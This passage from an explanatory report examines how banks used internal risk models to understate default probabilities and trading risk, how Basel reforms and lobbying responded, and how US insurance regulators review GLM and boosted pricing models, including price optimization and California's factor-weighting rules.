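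The internal approach ties the weight to the bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. In the foundation version, the rules supply the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at the time. For a company loan, the 2007 formula for capital as a share of the loan was

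capital = 1.06 × L × (D − PD) × M

L is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default, and M is an adjustment for the length of the loan. D is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse:

D = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R is the assumed correlation between borrowers. For a PD of 0.38%, R is about 0.22 and D is 8.3%. Subtracting the PD, which the bank should cover through interest and provisions, leaves 7.9%. With the standard values of 45% for L and 1.37 for M, the requirement is about €5.19 per €100 of lending.

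The requirement rises fastest at low PDs. Lowering an estimate from 2% to 1% saves about €1.90 of capital per €100, while lowering it from 0.5% to 0.1% saves about €3.40. The bank can use the saving to lend more or pay its shareholders.

### German banks' estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies how German banks moved to the new approach. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in its data applied, but they made about half of the loans. Each of them transferred its portfolios in stages over up to five years, as supervisors approved the models. The banks also reported PDs for portfolios they had not yet transferred, but those estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements.

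A company could therefore borrow from two of these banks when one had approval for the relevant portfolio and the other was still waiting. Both banks estimated the company's probability of default (PD) within a year, but only the approved bank could lower its capital requirement by estimating low. For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital. If the median PD of 0.38% was too low by that much, the correct requirement was between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100, not €5.19.

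Behn and colleagues also divided the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD and compared the estimates with actual defaults:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the average estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using reported PDs | Using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
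| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By this calculation the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. The data cover 2008 to 2012, which included a recession, so the shortfall might be smaller over a longer period. But the recession does not explain the difference between the approved portfolios and those still awaiting approval, where the same banks' estimates roughly matched or exceeded actual defaults.

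Banks do not seem to have lowered their existing estimates after a portfolio was approved, a change supervisors would have noticed. The underestimation was mainly in new loans. By 2010, it was about one percentage point greater for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable judgements that are hard to verify, such as a low opinion of a company's management. A bank can do this without altering the approved model, so a supervisor who examines only the model's design would miss it.

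### US banks' estimates for shared loans

In the United States, large loans often have several lenders, and regulators collect data on such loans of at least $20 million. Plosser and Santos used this data in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) to compare fifteen banks' estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. They checked which banks were above or below the median estimate for each loan.

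Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted assets tended to report lower PDs. The gap in PDs between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and not yet using the estimates to set their capital requirements, so their incentive to report low PDs came partly from the effect on future requirements.

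The link between banks' capital and their estimates remained after Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as their attitude to risk, which could otherwise have explained it. The link was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans they arranged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of the estimates.

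### Trading risk

Banks can also use internal models to calculate capital for their trading. The usual measure is value-at-risk, here the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors can check the model by counting breaches, the days when losses exceeded that figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 breaches a quarter.

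*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to the expected number, but the average was 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and below 0.2 in the years before and after. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, after controlling for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks.

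The Basel rules penalised frequent breaches, but the penalty could be too small to deter a bank. In simplified form, the capital requirement was three times the ten-day value-at-risk, rising to four times if the bank had ten or more breaches in a year. A bank with a true value-at-risk of $100 million therefore needed $300 million of capital. If it reported $70 million and its daily results followed a normal distribution, it would have about 13 breaches in a year and face the maximum multiplier, but it would still need only $280 million. However, it would also attract closer scrutiny and might have to change its model.

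The penalties began at five breaches a year. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that crossing the threshold made further under-reporting less costly, while model quality was unlikely to change abruptly there. This is weaker evidence than the link with falling capital, because banks with poor models are more likely to cross the threshold.

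### Innocent explanations

Much of the disagreement between banks about a borrower's risk is probably honest, rather than an attempt to lower capital requirements. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks' risk estimates for the same loans differed widely, but that only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences to credit models and private information as well as incentives.

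Even when banks estimate risk honestly, their estimates can be too low on the loans they win, an effect economists call the winner's curse. If three banks estimate a company's PD at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, the first will probably offer the best terms and win the loan. Over time it lends to more of the borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, even if the model is right on average for all applicants. This would explain why the German problem appeared mainly in new loans.

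Behn and colleagues reply that the German banks charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios while reporting lower risk for them. That suggests the banks knew about the risk. However, the researchers had to infer the rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The winner's curse also does not readily explain why banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company.

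Two other explanations fit the German data poorly. Supervisors approved the best-supported models first, so the approved portfolios should have had more accurate estimates. If rigid rules had prevented banks from correcting their models, the advanced version should have performed better because it allowed more discretion, but its gap between risk weights and losses was wider.

The two loan studies differ on which borrowers' risk was underestimated most. The German banks underestimated PD most for the safest borrowers, where a small change in PD saves the most capital. In the US data, low-capital banks' bias was larger for riskier borrowers, where saving the same capital takes a larger change in PD. Each team treats its own pattern as a sign of the motive to save capital, so neither pattern is strong evidence by itself. The link between low capital and low estimates is more convincing because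 it appears in all three studies.

Supervisors could supply the models, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The law would also apply to limits based on measured AI capability.

### The 2017 agreement

In December 2017 the Basel Committee withdrew some uses of internal models and reduced the benefit of others. Banks could no longer use their own models to set capital for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, system failures and lawsuits. They had to use a standard formula based on income and past losses instead. They also could no longer use the advanced version for loans to other banks and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, though they could still estimate these borrowers' probabilities of default.

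The committee also set minimum values for model inputs, including a PD of 0.05% for company loans. These minimums would have corrected little of the German underestimation. In the safest group of loans, the average reported PD was 0.06%, already above the minimum, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

The output floor limits the final result. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be lower than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard methods:

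risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal result) and (0.725 × standard result)

If the internal result is 50 and the standard result is 100, the bank must use 72.5. At a capital ratio of 8%, its requirement rises from 4 to 5.8. Reducing the internal result further, from 50 to 40, would not lower the requirement. A bank with an internal result of 90 could still save capital by reducing it to 80, so the floor only limits the reward for low estimates. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it does not constrain very low estimates in one portfolio if results elsewhere are high enough to keep the total above the floor.

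### The dispute over the floor

Banks objected that the floor penalises accurate models. If the internal result of 50 is correct, the bank must hold 45% more capital than its risks justify. Banks in Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden had particular reason to object because they held many mortgages with low past losses.

The floor can also encourage riskier lending. Suppose a bank already at the floor can lend to a safe company with an internal weight of 20% or a riskier one with a weight of 90%. If both have a standard weight of 100%, either loan adds 72.5% of its value to the bank's risk-weighted assets. The riskier company pays more interest, so the bank has an incentive to lend to it, the same incentive that critics found in the 1988 agreement.

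The Basel Committee said that banks' risk-weighted assets varied more than differences in actual risk could explain, which made their capital ratios hard to compare. It made the standard risk weights more detailed, but still let banks use their own models to reduce their capital requirement by up to 27.5% below what the standard weights would give.

Accuracy is also hardest to prove for the safest loans. Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, made this point in a 2014 remark that Behn and colleagues quote. With 1,000 independent borrowers and a true PD of 0.05%, a bank has a 61% chance of seeing no defaults in a year. At twice that PD, the chance is still 37%. A supervisor might need decades of data to tell the two PDs apart. The industry is right about how the floor affects a bank with accurate models, but nobody can easily identify which banks have accurate models for low-risk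 lending.

### What lobbying changed

In 2016 the committee had consulted on a floor of between 60% and 90%, and on ending internal models altogether for loans to banks and the largest companies. After opposition from banks and some European governments, it settled on 72.5% and kept the foundation version for those loans. More changes came when governments put the agreement into law:

| | Internal models for credit risk | Output floor | Position in early December 2026 |
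|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Kept, within the 2017 limits | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | In force since January 2025, apart from delayed rules on trading risk |
| United Kingdom | Kept, within the 2017 limits | 60% in 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| United States | The largest banks would lose them | Unnecessary for credit risk without internal models | Proposed in March 2026, not yet final |

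The EU's main concession is for companies without a credit rating, which normally have a standard weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, banks may use 65% when they calculate the floor if they estimate the company's PD at 0.5% or less. Few German companies have ratings, so the concession covers a lot of lending. For a bank that lent only to eligible companies, the standard result would fall from 100 to 65 and the floor from 72.5 to about 47, so the floor would no longer raise an internal result of 50.

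The concession also makes the floor depend on the estimates that the floor was meant to limit. If a bank reports a PD of 0.38% for a company whose true PD is 0.54%, the company qualifies when it should not. The German study found underestimates of that size.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its rules several times. When it moved the start to 2027, it cited the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans.

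The largest US banks calculate their capital requirements using both standard and internal methods and must meet the stricter result. In July 2023 regulators proposed to abolish the internal calculation for credit risk and extend stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the proposal failed because of opposition from Congress, the industry and Federal Reserve governors.

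The new proposal of 19 March 2026 would apply a single, mostly standard calculation to banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, 2026). The Federal Reserve approved it by six votes to one (Sullivan & Cromwell). Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, dissented.

Lobbying changed the amount of capital required much more than the treatment of models. The estimated increase in capital requirements was 16% for the banks covered by the 2023 proposal, and 9% for the largest banks under a 2024 revision (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The March 2026 package would reduce requirements for banks of all sizes (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026), but it would still abolish internal credit models (Hogan Lovells, *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame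 reproposal*).

Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, which made it harder for their risk teams to get money for the work. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve told Congress that she expected to finish the rules shortly, but gave no date.

### Machine learning in the ECB's guide

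Europe still lets banks use internal models, so its supervisors must decide how complex those models may be. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. EU law requires it to let a bank use internal models that meet the legal requirements, as the ECB (2025) acknowledges in its guide to internal models. It therefore has little room to refuse a model merely because it uses machine learning.

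In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, after the industry had asked for clarification. It expects banks to show that such models are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). It also expects robust governance (Management Solutions, 2025). The ECB kept the section when it updated the guide in June 2026 (Management Solutions, *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*).

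A bank that wants to replace a logistic regression with a boosted model therefore has to justify the change, and the output floor gives it less reason to try. If the bank's internal result is already below the floor, a better model cannot reduce its capital requirement, though it may still improve lending decisions. The floor may thus discourage machine learning in capital models even though it applies equally to every type of model.

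## How insurance rate review shapes pricing models

State insurance regulators review the price of a car or home policy along with the model behind it, whereas bank supervisors review a lender's models but usually let it set the price of a loan. Most states let an insurer use any type of model, although California prescribes part of the formula for car insurance. But a GLM is much easier to explain to a reviewer than a boosted model, so insurers often use boosting to find patterns in their data and then file a GLM that includes them.

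### From submission to approval

An insurer that wants to introduce a new pricing model for car insurance in Pennsylvania submits a rate filing through SERFF, the electronic system that most states use. The filing contains the proposed base price and factors, the evidence for them and an account of how the insurer built the model. It also normally shows how many existing customers' premiums would rise or fall, and by how much.

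Reviewers then apply the legal test that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The NAIC's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper, defines each term. A rate is excessive if it produces unreasonably high profits, and inadequate if it cannot cover expected losses and expenses and keep the insurer solvent. It is unfairly discriminatory if it treats similar risks differently without an actuarial or other justification. The ban on unfair discrimination affects models most, because the model determines which customers the insurer treats as similar.

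If the evidence has gaps, the reviewers send objections, and the insurer answers them or revises the filing. Pennsylvania has 60 days to decide on car insurance rates and can extend the period by another 30. Once the rates are in use, examiners can check that the insurer charges the rates it filed, and can require refunds or impose fines if it does not.

Other states give the insurer more freedom at the start. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) sorts their laws into several types:

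| Type of law | When the insurer may use new rates | Examples for car insurance, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the state approves them, or after a deadline passes without a refusal | California, New York, Pennsylvania |
| File and use | After filing, sometimes with a waiting period | Texas, Ohio, Colorado |
| Use and file | At once, if it files within a set period | Illinois, Missouri, Utah |
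| No file | At once, if it keeps records for the regulator | Wyoming, where the market is competitive |

The legal test is much the same everywhere, but the consequences of using an unfamiliar model vary by state. In Pennsylvania, each unanswered question about a boosted model can delay the new prices. In Illinois, the insurer can charge the new prices first and explain the model later, but may have to withdraw them. Florida lets car insurers either file 60 days in advance or start immediately and refund customers if the state finds the rates excessive.

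Reviews of home insurance rates have become slower. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* puts the average time from request to approval at 63 days, 41% longer than in 2010, which implies about 45 days then. The council is an industry body, and its *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025) attributes insurers' weak results to delays and reduced rate increases. The average covers all home filings, so it does not show how much of the delay comes from complex models.

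### The NAIC's review service

Since 2019 the NAIC has offered to review models for states that lack specialists. The NAIC (2025) set out the process in a draft manual that June:

1. The state collects the insurer's documents and checks a confidential database to see whether another state has already had the model reviewed.
2. If not, it asks for a review, and NAIC staff reply within two business days with a completion date.
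3. Staff write a technical report, which the state uses to prepare its objections.
4. Staff aim to review the insurer's answers within 30 days of receiving them.

Each state could request two initial reviews a month. The draft gave priority to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with exceptions for innovative models from smaller firms. The staff do not recommend approval or rejection, and they do not test whether a model has unequal effects on protected groups.

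These are targets, and insurers dispute how well the service works. The NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025) includes the comments the NAIC received before adopting a revised manual on 4 November. NAMIC, a trade body for mutual insurers, said its members generally found NAIC reviews slower than the states' own. The NAIC shares its reports on insurers' models only with regulators, and Allstate asked to see the reports on its own models.

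### Coefficients, p-values and trees

A reviewer can read a generalized linear model (GLM) one variable at a time. On the usual logarithmic scale, a coefficient of 0.182 multiplies the predicted cost by e^0.182, or about 1.20. The reviewer can compare that multiplier with the insurer's old one and with past claims.

The software also estimates the coefficient's uncertainty. If the standard error is 0.10, the coefficient is 1.82 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 7%. If the characteristic had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. In its 2020 white paper, the NAIC told reviewers to question p-values above 5%, but accepted that business judgement can sometimes justify them. It also warned that a low p-value is weak evidence if the insurer tried many variables. Among 1,000 useless variables, about one should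 have a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance.

Boosted models have no equivalent number. Age might appear in hundreds of splits, at different cut-offs and in combination with different variables, so there is no single coefficient to test. The algorithm has also searched the data for the best splits, which makes ordinary p-values misleading. For trees, the NAIC suggested other evidence in 2022:

| What the reviewer needs to know | Evidence for a GLM | Evidence for boosted trees |
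|---|---|---|
| How a variable affects the price | Its coefficient | A plot of the model's average prediction at each value, or of Shapley values |
| Whether the variable belongs in the model | A p-value or confidence interval | A ranking of how much each variable contributes |
| Whether the model is too complex | The reasons for including each interaction | The number and depth of the trees, the minimum data in each group and the learning rate, which limits each tree's influence |
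| How to reproduce a price | The formula and coefficients | Every tree as a diagram or set of rules, plus five to ten worked records |

The evidence for trees is less conclusive. Suppose high mileage raises expected claims by $100 for half of drivers and lowers them by $100 for the rest. A plot of the average effect would be flat, and a reviewer might conclude that mileage does not matter. A ranking of variables shows how heavily the model relies on each one, but the model may be relying on a chance pattern. Reviewers therefore need to see how well the model predicts claims that the insurer kept out of its training data. A common check sorts policies into groups by predicted cost and compares the average predicted and actual costs in each group. Like a bank's outcomes analysis, this works for any model, but it does not show whether an individual factor is justified.

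Penalised GLMs fall between the two. They shrink each coefficient towards zero unless the data strongly support it. They keep the readable form of a GLM, but the NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) still tells reviewers to find out why the insurer prefers a penalised GLM to a standard one.

Insurers objected to parts of the 2025 checklists. APCIA, another insurers' trade body, argued that p-values are not always meaningful because their usefulness depends on the dataset's size. The revised GLM checklist in the NAIC papers accepts other evidence, such as a test showing that predictions get worse without the variable. APCIA also doubted that printouts of "hundreds or thousands" of trees would be very informative. The 2022 guidance had treated full documentation as necessary to begin a review, but the checklist includes it among the items reviewers need only sometimes. One of the permitted formats,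 a table of every combination of characteristics, is impossible for most models. With 20 characteristics of five levels each, the table would have about 95 trillion rows.

The NAIC kept a requirement that insurers give a rational explanation of why each variable would affect risk. NAMIC had objected that insurers choose variables because they correlate with losses, and that explanations invite subjective judgements. The requirement covers GLMs, penalised GLMs and tree-based models, but it is harder to meet for a boosted model with hundreds of inputs. A statistician who reviewed filings for regulators warned at a conference for actuaries that too many variables with unclear links to risk can delay approval, according to an article reproduced by the consumer group United Policyholders. She advised keeping models simple enough for a six-year-old to understand.

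### Boosting for research, a GLM for the filing

An insurer can follow that advice and still benefit from boosting. In this invented example, it has 10,000 car policies, and its first GLM has one factor for young drivers and another for powerful cars:

| Driver and car | Policies | Actual cost per policy | GLM with separate factors | GLM with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ordinary | 6,000 | $420 | $400 | $420 |
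| Older, powerful | 2,000 | $540 | $600 | $540 |
| Young, ordinary | 1,500 | $720 | $800 | $720 |
| Young, powerful | 500 | $1,440 | $1,200 | $1,440 |

The first GLM doubles the cost for young drivers and multiplies it by 1.5 for powerful cars. It gets the total right for each age group and each type of car, but undercharges young drivers of powerful cars by $240 and overcharges young drivers of ordinary cars by $80. A boosted model trained on the same policies would estimate that a powerful car adds 29% to an older driver's cost and 100% to a young driver's.

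The insurer then adds that interaction to the GLM. The new base is $420, with factors of 1.714 for young drivers, 1.286 for powerful cars and a further 1.556 for drivers with both. A reviewer can check each of the four numbers in the filing, and the insurer has lost no accuracy.

Simplifying a real pricing model into tables for filing loses some accuracy. With 20 characteristics there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the insurer will file only a few. Suppose young drivers of powerful cars cost the insurer $1,640 in cities and $1,240 elsewhere, for a reason specific to that combination. A table that leaves out the combination predicts $1,440 for both. In *When stakes are high* (2022), Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté automated the conversion of a boosted model into generalized linear models (GLMs) and tested it on six public datasets of insurance claims. The GLMs, built from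 the boosted model's effects and interactions, closely approximated its predictions of claim frequency. This is good evidence that the compromise works with conventional rating data, but an insurer with hundreds of inputs would probably lose more accuracy.

As a different compromise, an insurer can use the boosted model to sort customers into tiers and file one factor for each tier. The reviewer can read those factors easily, but cannot tell why a customer is in a given tier without examining the boosted model. The NAIC therefore advises reviewers to examine any model that supplies inputs to another as thoroughly as the main one.

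### Price optimization

A transparent risk model does not guarantee that prices follow risk, because insurers can adjust prices after estimating risk. Price optimization is the practice of setting prices partly by how customers are likely to respond. Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer $1,100, including expenses, and pay $1,200. Raising the price to $1,320 would increase the profit on each driver who stays from $100 to $220. If the first driver has a 5% chance of leaving at the higher price and the second has a 60% chance, the expected profit rises to $209 on the first but falls to $88 on the second. The insurer therefore earns most by raising only the first driver's price, although both present the same risk.

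Allstate's filing in Maryland is the best-known case. According to a 2020 investigation by The Markup and Consumer Reports, Allstate told the state in 2013 that its prices were out of date for nearly all of its 93,000 customers there. It proposed to move each customer only part of the way to the new risk-based price, using a customer-retention model to help set the amount. Some customers who already paid high premiums would have faced increases of up to 20%, while others would have faced increases of at most about 5%. Customers who were due large reductions would have received reductions of less than 1%. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory.

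Maryland issued a bulletin against price optimization in 2014, and other states, including Ohio, California, Florida and Pennsylvania, followed in 2015. That November the NAIC adopted a white paper suggesting that states bar adjustments based on a customer's sensitivity to price, likelihood of shopping around or tendency to complain, but it left the decision to each state.

Insurers replied that they had always departed from their models' results for commercial reasons, for example by capping increases to keep customers from leaving. They argued that optimization only made these judgements more systematic. Allstate said it wanted to avoid losing customers to sudden increases. Insurers also pointed out that risk estimates are uncertain, so several prices can be actuarially reasonable. For the factor of 1.20 above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.99 to 1.46.

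The argument about caps is sound when the same cap applies to everyone and the insurer gradually moves to the risk-based price. The argument from uncertainty is weaker. The data may be consistent with any factor in that range, but they don't justify choosing high factors for loyal customers and low ones for customers who shop around. Accepting this argument would also give insurers the most freedom where their evidence about risk is poorest.

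The NAIC's current checklists make such adjustments easier to find. Insurers must disclose whether a model considers anything other than differences in expected losses. For a GLM, they must list each factor the model indicated beside the factor they propose, and highlight differences of more than 10%. APCIA objected to a similar list for tree-based models, because nobody adjusts thousands of trees by hand. So although a GLM is easier to read than a boosted model, it is also easier to adjust for commercial reasons.

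Pennsylvania has found another obscure part of rate filings, the factor insurers apply when a customer's information is "unknown". At the November 2025 meeting, Michael McKenney of the state's insurance department said insurers were using this category when a vendor's system was down or someone had misspelled a name. In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45% of policies. In another, the proposed price for an unknown territory was over 1,000% higher than for a known one, and the insurer removed it only after the department had raised the issue three times. Even a factor of 1.00 can be a surcharge, because if the average customer's factor is 0.90, a customer given 1.00 for an unknown score pays 11% more than average. Pennsylvania wanted common limits on the practice, but Missouri thought the states were unlikely to agree on them, and the insurance trade group APCIA warned against writing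 rules for extreme cases.

### Colorado's rules and outside vendors

Colorado goes beyond asking how a model works, with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. Regulation 10-1-1 implements the law by requiring insurers to keep an inventory of such data and models, oversee them and test them for discrimination. The regulation applied to life insurers from November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

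The law applies to both scorecards and neural networks if they use outside data. A 2023 draft rule on testing would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. If approval rates differed between groups by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points, the insurer would have had to look for the variables responsible. An insurer can run this test on a model that nobody can interpret, and a reviewer who reads a GLM's coefficients may still miss a variable that stands in for race.

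Insurers get much of their outside data from vendors. In March 2026, an NAIC working group was considering a system in which vendors would register with regulators if insurers used their products in ways that directly affect consumers. After industry comments, it was also considering narrower requirements, as Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) reports. By the summer meeting, according to Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2026), the group had released for comment a proposed framework for vendors whose data and models insurers use to price and underwrite property and casualty insurance, such as car and home cover.

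The NAIC has also been developing a tool for examining insurers' use of AI. In one exhibit, insurers would report how many of their models directly affect consumers, including models that only assist human decisions. In January, Iowa supported letting insurers give a range instead of an exact number, according to NOLHGA (2026), an association of the state funds that protect life and health policyholders when an insurer fails. Regulators may eventually use AI in their own reviews. NAMIC (2026) reported that by August, the NAIC's training sessions for regulators had covered its work on using AI to review pricing GLMs. If such tools prove reliable for boosted models too, insurers will have less reason to convert those models into GLMs before filing.

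## Rules that prescribe the model itself

Most states let an insurer choose its own pricing model and then ask it to justify the result. Three American rules have fixed part of the model itself. California has ranked the factors in car insurance prices since 1989, and for more than 30 years it made home insurers price wildfire risk from past losses instead of simulations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, required an old version of the FICO score for about two decades.

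All three rules lasted, though not always in the way their makers intended. For ten years car insurers complied with the ranking while giving the most weight to factors such as where a customer lived. Home insurers could not get around the wildfire rule in this way, and some stopped selling new policies. The old FICO score is still in use four years after the regulator approved two replacements.

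### Ranking the factors in car insurance

In 1987, when California insurers could set car insurance prices without state approval, two justices of the state's supreme court pointed out that good drivers in Los Angeles often paid more than bad drivers elsewhere. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to base car premiums, "in decreasing order of importance", on the driver's safety record, annual mileage, years of driving experience and any other factors the insurance commissioner allows.

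California's auto insurance rating law may be the only one in the country that refers to the weight of a rating factor, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000). The state therefore had to decide how to measure weight. In *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, Hunstad (1995) compared two methods and simulated their effects on premiums.

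An insurer multiplies a base rate by a number for each factor, as in most GLMs. California's regulations call this number a relativity. The ranking affects how customers share the total cost, not how much the insurer collects.

The California Code of Regulations' *Analysis of Rating Factors* requires the insurer to calculate its initial relativities by sequential analysis. The insurer studies the factors one at a time, in the order the law sets, and removes the cost differences that earlier factors already explain. In an actuary's example from the court case, drivers with up to four years' experience have an unadjusted relativity of 1.95. Their safety records and mileage have already raised their premiums by an average of 10%, so the insurer divides 1.95 by 1.1 to get a relativity of 1.77 for inexperience.

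When two factors reflect the same risk, the analysis attributes most of their shared effect to the one the insurer studies first. The insurer studies the frequency and cost of claims in the customer's area last. A GLM estimates all the factors together, with no such order. As the regulation is worded, an insurer therefore cannot take its initial relativities straight from a GLM, and a boosted model with interactions does not have a single set of relativities.

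The last factor can still have the largest effect. If drivers with similar records, mileage and experience cost much more in one district than another, location will have a wide range of relativities. The insurer must therefore also calculate each factor's weight, using the formula in the California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights*:

weight = B × Σ(i) E(i) × |R(i) − R|

B is the base rate, E(i) is the share of insured cars in category i, and R(i) is that category's relativity. R is the average relativity, which is 1 for factors that multiply. The weight is roughly the average dollar amount by which the factor raises or lowers a premium.

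### Pumping and tempering

If the weights are in the wrong order, the insurer has to change the relativities. Actuaries call it "tempering" to move them closer to the average and "pumping" to move them further away. Both use the same formula:

new relativity = average + C × (initial relativity − average)

The correction factor C is below 1 for tempering and above 1 for pumping, and the weight changes in the same proportion. Suppose an insurer has a base rate of $1,000 and uses four factors, with these invented relativities:

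| Factor | Category and share of cars | After sequential analysis | Location tempered | Other factors pumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Clean (80%) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| | Recent violations (20%) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Mileage | Low (50%) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| | High (50%) | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Experience | Long (80%) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| | Short (20%) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
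| Location | Country (60%) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| | City (40%) | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

After sequential analysis, location has a weight of 1,000 × (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30) = $240, driving record $80, mileage $60 and experience $48. The insurer can temper location with a correction factor of 0.199, which reduces its weight to $47.76, just below experience. It can instead pump the other three, raising their weights with correction factors of about 3, 4 and 5. The regulation allows either, but a corrected factor may not outweigh the next one by more than 0.25, so the insurer cannot pump much further than the ranking requires.

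The choice makes a large difference to an experienced driver with a clean record and low mileage:

| Where the driver lives | After sequential analysis | Location tempered | Other factors pumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | $1,126 | $918 | $713 |
| Country | $693 | $832 | $439 |

Tempering raises the careful country driver's premium by 20%, although she costs no more to insure. Pumping lowers careful drivers' premiums everywhere, but an inexperienced city driver with violations and high mileage would pay $4,133 instead of $1,852. Both methods move prices away from the costs found in the sequential analysis.

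### How insurers kept the heaviest factors

California's first rules, from 1989 and 1990, required all the optional factors together to weigh less than driving experience. They also capped premium increases, because the commissioner expected large increases outside the cities. A judge blocked the rules in May 1990, ruling that artificial weights were "not actuarially sound". For the next few years, insurers only had to carry out sequential analysis. In 1994 the state's insurance department published a study of over ten million records from the 11 largest insurers, which found that none of the insurers gave the three mandatory factors the required order of influence.

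The 1996 rules restored the ranking but left a large loophole, because driving experience had to outweigh only the average of the optional factors. State Farm, the state's largest car insurer, had weights of 20.65 for driving record, 13.64 for mileage and 10.51 for experience. Among its ten optional factors, location weighed 34.6 and gender and marital status together weighed 25.1. But six of the ten weighed less than 3, so the average was only 9.82 and the plan complied.

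The least important of the ten factors, the characteristics of a second driver, had a weight of 0.24. Without it the average would have been about 10.9, and the plan would have failed. An insurer could therefore use a heavily weighted factor by adding others that hardly affected anyone's premium.

Consumer groups sued, but the California Court of Appeal upheld the averaging rule in 2000 because it found the law ambiguous and its aims conflicting. The court gave some weight to testimony from a State Farm actuary, which it restated in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2001). The actuary predicted that the consumer groups' method would raise the company's premiums by at least 10% in most counties and lower them by that much in no more than three.

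The department's 1994 simulations were more reassuring. At least 90% of premium changes were either no more than 10% of the existing premium or in the direction voters had wanted, such as lower prices for good drivers. These simulations are probably the better guide to the current system because they compared each optional factor separately with the mandatory ones, as the state's rules now do.

Consumers Union (2006), which campaigned for a stricter rule, published the weights in one large insurer's 2004 plan. Gender and marital status had a weight of 30.05 and ZIP code 29.50, compared with 23.89 for driving record. The insurers' lobby had resisted earlier proposals. The Alliance of American Insurers testified that new weighting methods would generate arbitrary rates (Insurance Journal, 2002).

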